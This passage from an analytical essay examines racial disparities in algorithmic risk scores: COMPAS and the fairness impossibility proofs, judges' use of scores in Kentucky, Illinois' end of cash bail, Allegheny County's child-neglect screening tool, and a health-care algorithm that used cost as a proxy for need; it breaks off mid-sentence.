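COMPAS, the commercial score behind the fairness field's best-known dataset, uses many more questions than Kentucky's checklist and rates people from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's 2016 investigation, described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014. The reporters treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of another arrest within two years, then checked the predictions against county records.

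| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Labelled low risk, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrested, among those labelled higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica focused on the first two rows. Its finding that false positives were nearly twice as common for Black defendants comes from the first row. The opposite mistake, a low score for someone police did rearrest, was more common for white defendants.

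Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the "higher risk" label should mean the same thing for every defendant. The last row largely supports the company, since police rearrested similar shares of the Black and white defendants labelled higher risk. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended COMPAS on similar grounds in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They tested calibration, which compares Black and white defendants' rearrest rates at every score instead of at one cut-off, and COMPAS passed.

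Black defendants were still three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, a stricter cut-off than the one some critics of its investigation thought too low. Differences in criminal record did not explain the whole gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, looked only at people with no new arrest and found that the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge.

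### Why a score fails one test or the other

Both sides had their figures right, and computer scientists soon proved that an imperfect score must fail one of the two tests when groups have different base rates. In a hypothetical example, a court scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, and police later rearrest 50% of group A and 30% of group B. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people police later rearrest, and police rearrest 60% of the people it flags.

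| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Rearrested and flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 200 | 120 |
| Not rearrested in total | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = 17% |

The tool follows the same rule in both groups. But it flags more people in group A, so it also flags more of them wrongly, and group A has fewer people without a new arrest to divide those mistakes among. Chouldechova expressed the relationship as a formula:

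false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of flagged people whom police rearrest, and s is the share of rearrested people whom the tool had flagged. If two groups have the same v and s but different p, their false positive rates must differ.

A developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 17% by flagging fewer people. But if a flag must still mean a 60% chance of rearrest, the tool would identify only about 129 of the 500 people whom police will rearrest, instead of 300. In the Broward County data, Chouldechova found that the same change would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants whom police later rearrested. She thought it would be better in some cases to let the meaning of a flag differ slightly between groups, which makes it much easier to lower the false positive rate. A developer could do this by setting a higher cut-off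 for Black defendants, where the law allows it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that needs no cut-off. It concerns three fairness conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, and both groups should have the same average score among people who will be rearrested and among people who will not.

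A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of people whom police will rearrest and y the average score of everyone else, with each the same in both groups. In group A, 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5. In group B, 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a program's.

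So the gap that ProPublica found could arise even with a well-built program, and it could still do harm. If a court held every flagged person in jail for 30 days and released everyone else, people in group A with no later arrest would spend an average of 12 days in jail, compared with about 5 in group B. Chouldechova proved that, in general, the average extra penalty for such people in group A equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the harsh and the lenient penalty.

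### What a rearrest rate measures

The proofs take base rates as given. In the Broward County data, police rearrested 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white ones within two years. These figures depend on both what defendants did and what police noticed, and police record more crime where they patrol more.

Suppose that 600 people in each of the example's groups commit a new offence, but police catch 500 of them in group A and 300 in group B. The records then show base rates of 50% and 30%, as before. The tool flags 500 people in group A and 300 in group B, and it passes Northpointe's test, although the same number of people reoffended in each group.

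Nobody knows how much of the Broward County gap arose this way. If Black and white defendants had reoffended equally often, police would have had to catch Black reoffenders about 1.3 times as often as white ones to produce the recorded figures. That is possible, since police leave many crimes unsolved. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

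Policing probably doesn't explain the whole gap in base rates. Green (2022), a critic of pretrial risk scores, accepts in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that Black Americans are at higher risk of committing crimes even after allowing for unequal arrests. Green attributes this to social conditions created by past and present discrimination. If that is right, the gap comes partly from policing and partly from poverty and segregation. Both causes lie outside the program, as the cause claim says, and retraining it on the same records would not remove either one.

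### What judges did with the scores

In the 2018 bail simulation by Jon Kleinberg and others, the large cuts in jailing depended on courts following the algorithm, but Kentucky's judges were free to disregard theirs.

Kentucky has used risk scores since 1976. In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release defendants scored as low or moderate risk without requiring money. About 90% of cases qualified, but judges had been granting such release in only about a third. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

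The method of scoring stayed the same, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. Albright compared defendants who scored just below 14 points, where the recommendation stopped, with defendants who scored just above, before and after the law. Among those just below, the recommendation made release without money bail 50% more common. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime.

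Among people with low or moderate risk scores, the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Black and white defendants in this group had fared about equally before the law, but afterwards white defendants were about 10 points more likely to be released without money bail. Albright calculated that the racial gap across all risk levels would have been 3.3 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of it came from judges' choices rather than differences in scores.

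These choices varied mostly between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often, and this accounted for most of the widening. Elected judges in racially mixed areas may have expected the law to protect them less from political criticism. But when Albright controlled for whether a county was rural, the link with the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant, so something else about cities could be responsible.

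An ordinary audit of the Kentucky tool would have missed this gap, because it appeared between Black and white defendants with identical scores. But Black defendants were also better off than before the recommendation. Withdrawing the recommendation would have narrowed the gap by making judges less lenient towards everyone, especially towards white defendants.

In a 2018 article in the *Minnesota Law Review*, Megan Stevenson found that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points after the law, but that more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). Before Albright, Stevenson had also found that judges with mostly white defendants became more lenient than others.

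*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges who override a risk score know something the algorithm does not. It studied a large mid-Atlantic city where the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and compared each judge's results with an estimate of what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

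The remaining 10% of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They were much less likely than their colleagues to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. This is good evidence against assuming that a judge's discretion protects Black defendants from a biased score.

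The study by Angelova and colleagues supports following the algorithm more often if the aim is to reduce missed hearings and arrests while jailing the same number of people. It does not help decide how many people to jail, because they held each judge's release rate fixed. In Kentucky the legislature made that choice. It set the cutoff for recommending release at 14, although recommending release only for scores below 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Albright points out that the legislature could have used the same predictions with either cutoff.

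### How much risk justifies jail

Stevenson and Sandra Mayson's survey on the value of liberty addressed this choice by measuring the harm of crime and jail time on the same scale. Suppose, hypothetically, that people think a month in jail is as bad as being robbed. A court that jails ten people for a month to prevent one robbery then does ten times as much harm as it prevents. This comparison gives the defendant's suffering the same weight as the victim's, which is reasonable when no court has convicted the defendant.

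Real risk scores, such as those from COMPAS, are far from what such a calculation would require. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people COMPAS flagged as likely to commit a violent crime were arrested for one within two years. If those arrests were spread evenly, 100 flagged people would have fewer than one violent arrest a month. Even if they committed three times as many violent crimes as police recorded, a court would have to jail about 40 of them for a month to prevent one violent crime. That might still be worthwhile if the crime were a murder, but the category also includes robbery and aggravated assault.

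Green objects to judging fairness only at the moment of decision, an approach Green calls "formal algorithmic fairness". A risk score that made no errors would pass the usual tests. But if courts jailed everyone it marked as dangerous, they would jail a larger share of Black defendants, who are more likely to have grown up in conditions that lead to crime. In Green's view, that would punish Black communities for an injustice they had already suffered.

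Green's alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", starts by asking whether a gap in the data reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision will make that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, Green accepts the ordinary fairness metrics. Otherwise, Green argues, reformers should work on what happens before and after the decision. They can reduce the racial gap in risk itself through, for example, schooling, welfare and housing, which research has linked to lower crime. They can also make a high score less damaging by detaining fewer people or offering treatment and practical help. They should ask whether an algorithm would be useful only after taking these steps, and it may be useful for something other than scoring defendants. Several American states use algorithms to help clear old criminal records.

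Green calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness. The proofs still hold, but they matter less if a high score leads to the kind of help Mayson proposed instead of jail. But better schools and housing take years to reduce crime, and courts have to deal with tonight's arrests. Even under a very lenient system, judges would probably hold a few people and would need some way to choose them.

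Some of the programme could happen quickly, though. Green cites several places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without an increase in reoffending. Green also cites research in which detention prevented crime while people were in jail but made them more likely to offend later, so it had no net effect on crime.

### Illinois without cash bail

On 18 September 2023 the Pretrial Fairness Act ended cash bail throughout Illinois. Under the Act, courts can no longer jail defendants before trial on many less serious charges. For other charges, prosecutors can ask a judge to detain the defendant, and the judge holds a hearing. This is a structural reform in Green's sense, because it changes what courts can do to defendants instead of how well courts predict what defendants will do. The reform is only partial, since courts can still jail people they consider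 dangerous.

The number of people in Illinois jails awaiting trial fell at first. In *Short-Term Trends in Jail Bookings & Populations After the Pretrial Fairness Act*, Olson and Stemen found that it dropped by 14% between the summer of 2023 and the three months from October, compared with a usual seasonal drop of about 3%. They estimated that the jails held about 12,200 people awaiting trial each day, 1,500 fewer than they would have held without the Act. The drop exceeded the usual seasonal change by 10 percentage points in Cook County, which contains Chicago, and by 15 points in rural counties.

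The Act did less to reduce racial inequality. Sims (2025), in *Policymaking and Pretrial Fairness*, used daily lists of prisoners from several suburban and rural jails. After the Act, the jails held fewer people, and those they held were more likely to face violent charges and less likely to be women. The percentage of prisoners who were people of colour did not change.

Many people of colour can benefit even if their share of the jail population stays the same. If a jail holds 200 people, 120 of them people of colour, and releases 15% of each group, it then holds 102 people of colour, which is 18 fewer but still 60% of the jail. Sims concludes that fewer people of colour were in jail. The unchanged percentage suggests that cash bail was not the main cause of the racial imbalance in these jails, or that the decisions that replaced it were about as unequal. The study did not cover Chicago,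 where the result could be different.

By July 2025 much of the fall in jail numbers had reversed. *Front & Center Newsletter #11* (Griffin, 2025), from Loyola University Chicago's Center for Criminal Justice, reports that the state still held fewer people awaiting trial than before the Act, but that Cook, Lake, Kane and a few other large counties held more. The Act makes it hard to detain someone at the start of a case, but much easier to jail someone who later breaks the conditions of release. For example, a defendant who misses hearings can get up to 30 days in jail. Lawyers and officials around the state told the centre that such violations had accumulated in the second year, though its researchers were still checking whether they explained the rise.

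The state was also supervising many more people outside jail. Most Illinois counties once had no pretrial services, but a new state agency now provides them in 82 counties. Griffin reports that the total number of people in jail awaiting trial or under supervision rose by 17%, or about 6,500, between the start of the Act and July 2025. As with Promise's tracking app, whether this expands control depends on how many of those supervised would otherwise have been in jail.

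Opponents of the Act had expected a rise in crime. In August 2025 the White House ordered a review of federal funding for states that had ended cash bail, and a press release blamed such laws for a "crime spree". David Olson, whose centre was evaluating the Act, told CNN that crime did not seem to have gone up.

The increase continued in Cook County. According to The Chicago Reporter, the jail held more than 5,800 people a day in early 2026, more than before the Act. Black arrestees stayed for more than 70 days on average, compared with 47 for white arrestees. With those lengths of stay, a jail that admitted equal numbers of Black and white people would still hold about three Black prisoners for every two white ones.

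Prosecutors' policy probably explains part of the rise. Eileen O'Neill Burke became the county's chief prosecutor in December 2024. In her first calendar year, her office sought detention in more than half of cases with common gun-possession charges, over twice the rate in her predecessor's last year. The county also phased out the sheriff's electronic monitoring programme, which had been an alternative to jail for some defendants.

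The gun policy mostly affects Black residents. Nearly four in five people arrested for gun possession in Chicago between 2021 and March 2026 were Black, and some of these arrests began with traffic stops, which disproportionately involve Black drivers. The Chicago Reporter cites research showing that detention of Black men aged 18 to 40 on these charges has risen by 60% since the Act. It gives no figure for white men and no racial breakdown of the jail population before and after the Act, so the Black share of that population may or may not have risen. Burke's supporters could reply that Black Chicagoans also suffer most from shootings. Sharone Mitchell Jr., who heads the county's public defenders, said the trend suggests that policy increasingly drives these detentions, more than assessments of each person's risk.

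### What this means for reformers

People who want fairer risk scores should pay more attention to what courts do with them. In Kentucky, who went home depended heavily on the cutoff for recommending release and on how willing judges were to follow the recommendation. Equalising the tool's error rates would have changed neither. To find out whether a score harms Black defendants, an auditor has to count releases by race in each county and keep counting for years, because judges can gradually return to their old habits.

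The criticism that fixing algorithms leaves the causes of racial inequality in place also applies to ending cash bail. Illinois ended cash bail but left police, prosecutors and judges with considerable discretion, and in Cook County a change of prosecutor helped to refill the jail. Much of the racial gap arises before anyone sets bail, from living conditions and from decisions about whom to stop and what to charge, which the Illinois law did not address.

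Neither state offers much support for the legitimation claim. Kentucky used risk scores for decades and still jailed people who could not pay, as one would expect if the scores had made deeper reform seem unnecessary. But the legislature also used the scores to press for more releases, and judges resisted.

Both kinds of reformer also need to say whether they want to jail fewer Black people or to reduce the share of prisoners who are Black. A law that halved the jail population equally across races would achieve the first aim but not the second. An abolitionist would probably call that a success, while someone who wants equal treatment might see little progress. Cook County's jail population fell in late 2023, which was progress towards the first aim, but by early 2026 the jail held more people than before the Act.

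## Child-neglect screening in Allegheny County: a smaller racial gap in a contested system

Child protection agencies, like courts, use predictions to decide what to do about people who may have done nothing wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff have used a risk score since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. After the county adopted the score, the gap between Black and white families narrowed, both in investigations and in removals of children from home, although many critics had expected the score to widen racial inequality. The evidence that the score helped is stronger than any comparable evidence from Los Angeles or Kentucky.

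### From a phone call to a removal

A case starts when someone reports a child to the authorities. Many reports come from teachers, police officers and doctors, who must by law report suspected maltreatment, and others come from relatives, neighbours and anonymous callers. State staff then sort the reports. The county must investigate every report of abuse, but its call screeners can choose which of the others to investigate. Most of those allege neglect, which is a broad category. Of the reports that screeners could choose whether to investigate between 2010 and 2019, 29% alleged inadequate physical care, 22% a carer's drug or alcohol use and 11% a missing or inadequate home, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

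The screener reads the allegation, looks up the family's history and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each child in the home a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. If that score is 18 or more and the report includes a child of 16 or under, the screen shows a high-risk label instead of a number. The default is then to investigate, and a supervisor has to approve any exception. Low scores for households with only older children produce a low-risk label and a recommendation not to investigate, which staff are free to ignore. In all other cases the screener sees the number and gets no recommendation. A supervisor makes the final decision.

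An investigator from a regional office, who does not see the score, then visits the home and talks to people such as teachers and relatives. The investigation must end within 60 days. The county may close the matter, open a case and offer or require services, or ask a court to remove the child. Parents whose child is removed can face a long fight to regain custody, as the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) points out.

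### What the score predicts

The score estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County describes this as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". But removal is an imperfect measure of harm, much as rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending, because a child's injuries may go unnoticed and a court may remove a child who would have been safe at home.

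The model draws on records about everyone named in the report, including parents, other adults in the home and alleged perpetrators. The records cover courts, jail, other county services, the child's birth and earlier reports to child protection. The first version also used public assistance records, which the county dropped in 2018. Race is not an input. Screeners could already look up most of this history before 2016, but they had little guidance on how to use it, and the county could not tell whether they had read it.

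### A smaller gap in investigations and removals

Rittenhouse and colleagues obtained county records covering 2010 to 2020. They analysed 79,725 neglect reports from before October 2019, to keep the pandemic from distorting the results. They counted a report as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as white if it named a white child but no Black child.

Before the county introduced the tool in August 2016, screeners sent reports about Black children for investigation 11 percentage points more often than reports about white children. Among reports with similar allegations, similar children and the same risk score, the gap was 6 points. The researchers calculated these scores retrospectively, since the tool did not yet exist. After the tool was introduced, the overall gap fell by 3.3 points, or 31%, and the gap between similar reports fell by 3.1 points, or nearly half.

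A before-and-after comparison may pick up the effects of changes other than the tool. For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues could check for such effects using abuse reports, which the county investigates whatever the score. If the county had, for example, trained all its investigators to avoid racial bias in 2016, the gap in removals should have narrowed after abuse reports too. But without adjustment for other differences, the gap in removals within three months fell by 1.9 points after neglect reports and by only 0.2 after abuse reports. With adjustment, the researchers attribute a fall of 1.7 points, or 48% of the original gap, to the tool. This estimate narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, although the simpler before-and-after estimate met it easily.

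The check cannot rule out a new policy that affected only neglect cases, though the researchers knew of no other change in procedure at the time. The county is more cautious. Its *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), which summarises a second evaluation by two Stanford University researchers, credits the tool together with "surrounding policy and practice changes". For instance, after the tool arrived, the county opened cases for 20% fewer of the neglect reports it investigated, but also for 18% fewer of the abuse reports, so most of the drop for neglect had a cause other than the tool.

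The Stanford researchers estimated that the racial gap in investigations had shrunk by 32% and that the gap in removals had disappeared, but neither result was statistically significant, and the later period they studied included the pandemic. The county's summary also lists an early estimate by Rittenhouse and colleagues that 73% of the gap in removals had closed, but the published figure is 48%.

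Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract to the county. They still work with the county and have interests in a data consulting company, and they disclose all of this. Someone with no stake in the tool should repeat the analysis, and researchers can apply to the county for the data.

The improvement in screening may not have lasted, either. The gap in investigations narrowed sharply in the first year and then partly returned, though it stayed smaller among the reports with the highest scores.

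### Fewer Black removals, slightly more white ones

A gap can close because the worse-off group does better or because the other group does worse. The study's tables show roughly which happened here. The figures below are percentage-point changes in neglect cases after the county introduced the tool, unadjusted for other trends.

| | Black reports | White reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent for investigation | −4.0 | −0.7 | −3.3 |
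| Child removed within three months | −1.4 | +0.5 | −1.9 |

About three-quarters of the narrowing of the racial gap in removals therefore came from fewer removals after reports involving Black children, and a quarter from more removals after reports involving white children. With over 4,000 neglect reports involving Black children a year, a drop of 1.4 points means that roughly 60 fewer reports a year ended in a removal. Other changes in the county could have raised or lowered the rates for both groups together, so the last column is more reliable than the first two.

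The default of investigating high-scoring reports seems to explain much of the smaller gap. Before the tool, among reports with high scores, screeners were about 9 percentage points more likely to investigate those about Black children than those about white children. The default made investigation more likely for both groups, but the rate for white children had more room to rise, and the gap fell by 6 points. Among reports with lower scores, investigations that led to no removal became less common. These results suggest that a rule about what to do with a score can matter more than the score itself, as it did in Kentucky, though there the rule widened the gap.

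Screeners also seem to have made fewer mistakes. The share of reports that they turned away but that were followed by a child's removal within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white reports and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black ones. The share that they sent for investigation but that led to no finding of maltreatment fell by 18% for both groups. Both measures depend on the agency's later decisions being right about the family, which the agency's critics dispute.

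Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), its first evaluation of the tool, found that the gap in case openings between Black and white children narrowed because the county opened cases for more white children. Whether that is progress depends on whether an open case helps a family.

### Workers who disagree with the score

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared workers' decisions with those the tool's score alone would have produced, using data from the tool's first two years, August 2016 to July 2018. Under the score alone, the investigation rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children. When workers made the decisions with the tool, the gap was 9 points.

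The researchers also observed and interviewed screeners, who looked at the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's weaknesses. One screener, quoted in a shorter account from the research group GroupLens (2022), said that somebody's time in prison ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

This is compatible with Rittenhouse and colleagues' finding because the comparisons differ. Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with the tool alone, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with workers before the tool existed. Rittenhouse and colleagues object, correctly, that the county never meant the tool to decide alone, but some critics fear that a future government short of money might let it. Cheng and colleagues also found that workers' decisions with the tool were somewhat less unequal than their earlier ones. On this evidence, workers with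 the tool produced a smaller racial gap than either produced alone.

It is not clear why discretion helped here when it widened the gap in Kentucky's courts. Screeners had information the model lacked, such as the details of the current allegation, but so did judges. A separate study, Wildeman's (2026) *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, suggests that child welfare workers do not defer much to scores. In verbatim transcripts of their discussions, caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When a score disagreed with their own view, they usually kept their view and said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or lacked context.

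### Choices inside the tool

*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, examined a version of the tool that the county had used in 2021. It argues that the tool's developers made policy through what appeared to be technical choices. The developers had called one cut-off for choosing the model's inputs "rather arbitrary", but a different cut-off could have changed whether, for example, a psychiatric diagnosis counted against a family.

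The audit's main example is the decision to give a whole household the score of its highest-scoring child. If a caller reports a five-year-old who scores 5 and has a 15-year-old sibling who scores 18, the screener sees a high-risk family. Under this policy, the tool labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households.

Household size probably contributes to this difference, because reports about Black families in the county tend to name more children. If every child had an independent 10% chance of scoring 18 or more, a household with one child would have a 10% chance of the high-risk label and a household with three would have a 27% chance. Siblings' scores are usually similar, so the real effect is smaller. The county can reply that its staff have to assess every child in a report under a policy older than the tool, but it could meet that duty by showing screeners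 each child's score.

The ACLU also objects to the use of jail and mental health records, which reflect past disparities in whom the authorities watched. Many of the inputs describe things a parent can't change, so a family that has resolved its problems may still get a high risk score years later.

The audit and the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues can both be right. If the county investigated every high-risk household and no others, it would treat families with the same label identically, but it would investigate 33% of Black households and 20% of other households. The default can remove a screener's bias between similar families, but it leaves in place whatever made one group's scores higher.

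### A randomised trial in Colorado

All the Allegheny studies judge the agency by its own decisions, which is a weakness. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) instead used hospital records in an experiment in a large Colorado county. The county was trying out a similar tool, also built by Vaithianathan's team. From November 2020 to March 2022, a computer randomly determined whether the teams that screened reports could see a family's scores. The trial covered 4,681 children. High scores did not trigger a default decision, and staff knew that scores would be missing for some families.

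Hospital admissions for injuries were later 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see. That result was only weakly significant (p = 0.068), but a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved (p = 0.046). The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores, so they seem to have chosen better which families to investigate. Grimon and Mills think that with the score, the teams did not have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed.

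The trial provides much less evidence about race, because only 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-risk Black child than another low-risk child. With it, the rates were similar. The estimated effect is large, but some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. The racial gap in hospital visits also appeared to shrink, but the change could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for such gaps, but Grimon and Mills withdrew it after tracing it to a software problem. Allegheny County's 2024 summary relied on the earlier version and lists the reduction in hospital disparities as statistically significant.

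Even so, the injury result matters for Allegheny because it gives some reason to think that better screening protects children, and that investigating fewer low-risk Black families need not leave children in danger.

### Who gets reported

Virginia Eubanks objected in *Automating Inequality* that most of the racial imbalance in Allegheny's system arises before any screener sees a report, when teachers, nurses and neighbours decide whom to report. Black people make up 13.5% of the county's residents, but about half of all reports involve a Black child. Eubanks also pointed out that the county's data mostly cover people who use public services, so a parent who pays for private therapy or drug treatment has fewer records in the system.

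The score's inputs include earlier reports, so even a neighbour's groundless call can count against a family when the next call comes in. This is a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing.

In *Torn Apart* (2022), the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts calls child protection "family policing" and argues that it watches and punishes Black families for conditions that poverty and racism have created. She wants to abolish it and give families money, housing and care instead. More than half of Black children in the United States will go through an investigation before they turn 18, according to figures the ACLU cites. For Roberts, an agency that spread its investigations more evenly would still threaten to take children from parents who needed help.

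J. Khadijah Abdurahman applies the same reasoning to research on the tool and rejects the question of whether the tool produces fair outcomes. Cheng and colleagues, who had asked that question, acknowledge the criticism but still see some value in measuring how the tool affects families.

### Poverty, risk and unwarranted disparity

Defenders of child protection answer that Black children are reported more often partly because more of them are in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues review evidence that racial differences in confirmed maltreatment across the United States are about as large as those in infant deaths and premature births, which do not depend on a caseworker's opinion. Poverty raises the risk of maltreatment, and several studies find that extra income lowers it. When researchers compare families with similar incomes, the racial gaps in reports and foster care shrink and, in some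 studies, reverse.

This explains part of the gap but does not justify it. If Black children face more danger because their families are poorer, the cause is largely outside the agency, and Roberts could cite the same studies to argue for giving families money. A high rate of need is a reason to help families, but it does not show that investigating them is the right way to do so. However, a housing subsidy will not protect a child in immediate danger.

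Differences in risk don't explain the whole racial gap either. Some studies have found that doctors are quicker to suspect abuse when an injured child is Black and more likely to miss it when the child is white. The economist Jason Baron and his colleagues tried to measure the unwarranted part of the gap in foster care, meaning the part that remains between children who face the same risk of future maltreatment if left at home. In Michigan, they found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same risk. Call screeners accounted for at most 19% of that difference, and later decisions accounted for the rest.

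Rittenhouse and colleagues applied a similar method to Allegheny. They estimated that the unwarranted gap in investigations was about 9 to 10 percentage points before the tool and 6 to 7 afterwards. They treated placement in foster care soon after a rejected report as a sign of maltreatment, so biased removals would distort the measure. But the narrowing agrees with their other results. It also supports the view of county official Dalton, who told StateScoop that the data contain biases but that the tools help workers decide with less bias than they would by instinct.

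### How far better screening can reach

The cause claim, that correcting an algorithm leaves most of the harm in place, needs some qualification after Allegheny. The county gave a program to biased or inconsistent decision-makers, rather than correcting a biased program, and afterwards the racial gap in removals following a neglect report fell by about half. For the families concerned, this affected whether they kept their children. If critics had persuaded the county to reject the tool, more Black children might have ended up in foster care.

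Oregon may have made that mistake in 2022, when it stopped using its own tool because of worries about its effect on Black families. Earlier that year, the Associated Press had reported on concerns about the Allegheny tool. But Rittenhouse and colleagues warn that their results may not apply elsewhere, especially in places without a default for high scores.

The claim holds up much better for the system as a whole. Relative to population, people in Allegheny reported Black families about six times as often as other families between 2010 and 2019, and the county investigated them about eight times as often. If screeners had sent equal shares of the reports about Black and white families for investigation, the county would still have investigated Black families about six times as often. These rough calculations count residents of all ages instead of only children, but they show how little equal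 screening could do about the gap in reporting, which Rittenhouse and colleagues agree a screening tool cannot change. To reduce that gap, the county would have to change who has to report families and for what, or reduce the poverty behind many of the reports.

The claim that fairness metrics cannot show whether an institution should be making a decision at all also holds. Equal investigation rates would satisfy demographic parity whether or not investigations helped families. Colorado's hospital records provide some evidence of whether they help, since they measure what happened to the children. But the trial kept the number of investigations roughly constant, so it can't show whether the county should carry out half as many, or none. To test Roberts's alternative, a trial could take families reported for a lack of food or decent housing, with no sign of immediate danger, and randomly offer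 some of them money instead of an investigation.

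## The health-care algorithm that counted cost as need

A high score can lead to an investigation of a family in Allegheny County, but in many American hospitals it brings extra care, so a biased program harms people by leaving them out. One widely used program gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients because it based the scores on predicted costs. Researchers found a way to remove most of the gap. American kidney specialists later took race out of the formula that estimates kidney function, and transplant centres then gave waiting time back to people whom the old formula had delayed.

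### How lower spending becomes a lower score

Health systems offer "high-risk care management" to patients with complicated illnesses, who get dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because this care is expensive, health systems use commercial software to help choose the patients. The industry estimates that companies apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

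Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one of these tools at a large academic hospital. The tool scored patients using a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

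The developer had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. This was reasonable, since sicker people cost more on average and the programme was partly meant to save money. But spending also depends on how much care people manage to get.

Suppose two women, one white and one Black, both have diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney disease. The white woman sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $9,800 a year. The Black woman's care costs $8,000 because she can't easily get time off work, or because her doctor refers her to specialists less often. Neither file includes race, but the Black woman's shows fewer visits and smaller bills, and past patients with similar files went on to cost less. The program therefore predicts, correctly, that she will cost less next year. If the hospital considered patients for extra help only when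 their predicted cost was at least $9,000, it would consider only the white woman.

The two women are invented, but the difference in their costs is realistic. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

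### Calibrated for cost but not for illness

The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. At the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure.

Yet the program passed a calibration test for the outcome it predicted. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 and white patients' care $4,995. An auditor who checked only those predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. This supports the scope claim in a limited way, because a fairness metric applied to the developer's target doesn't test whether that target is the right one. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem using much the same test, with illness instead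 of cost as the outcome.

They then simulated a program without the gap. Starting at the cut-off, they replaced healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair were equally ill. Among patients above the 97th percentile, the Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not expect to achieve this in practice, because the simulation used illnesses that a program would have to predict. When the researchers trained new programs on different targets, the effect was smaller but still large:

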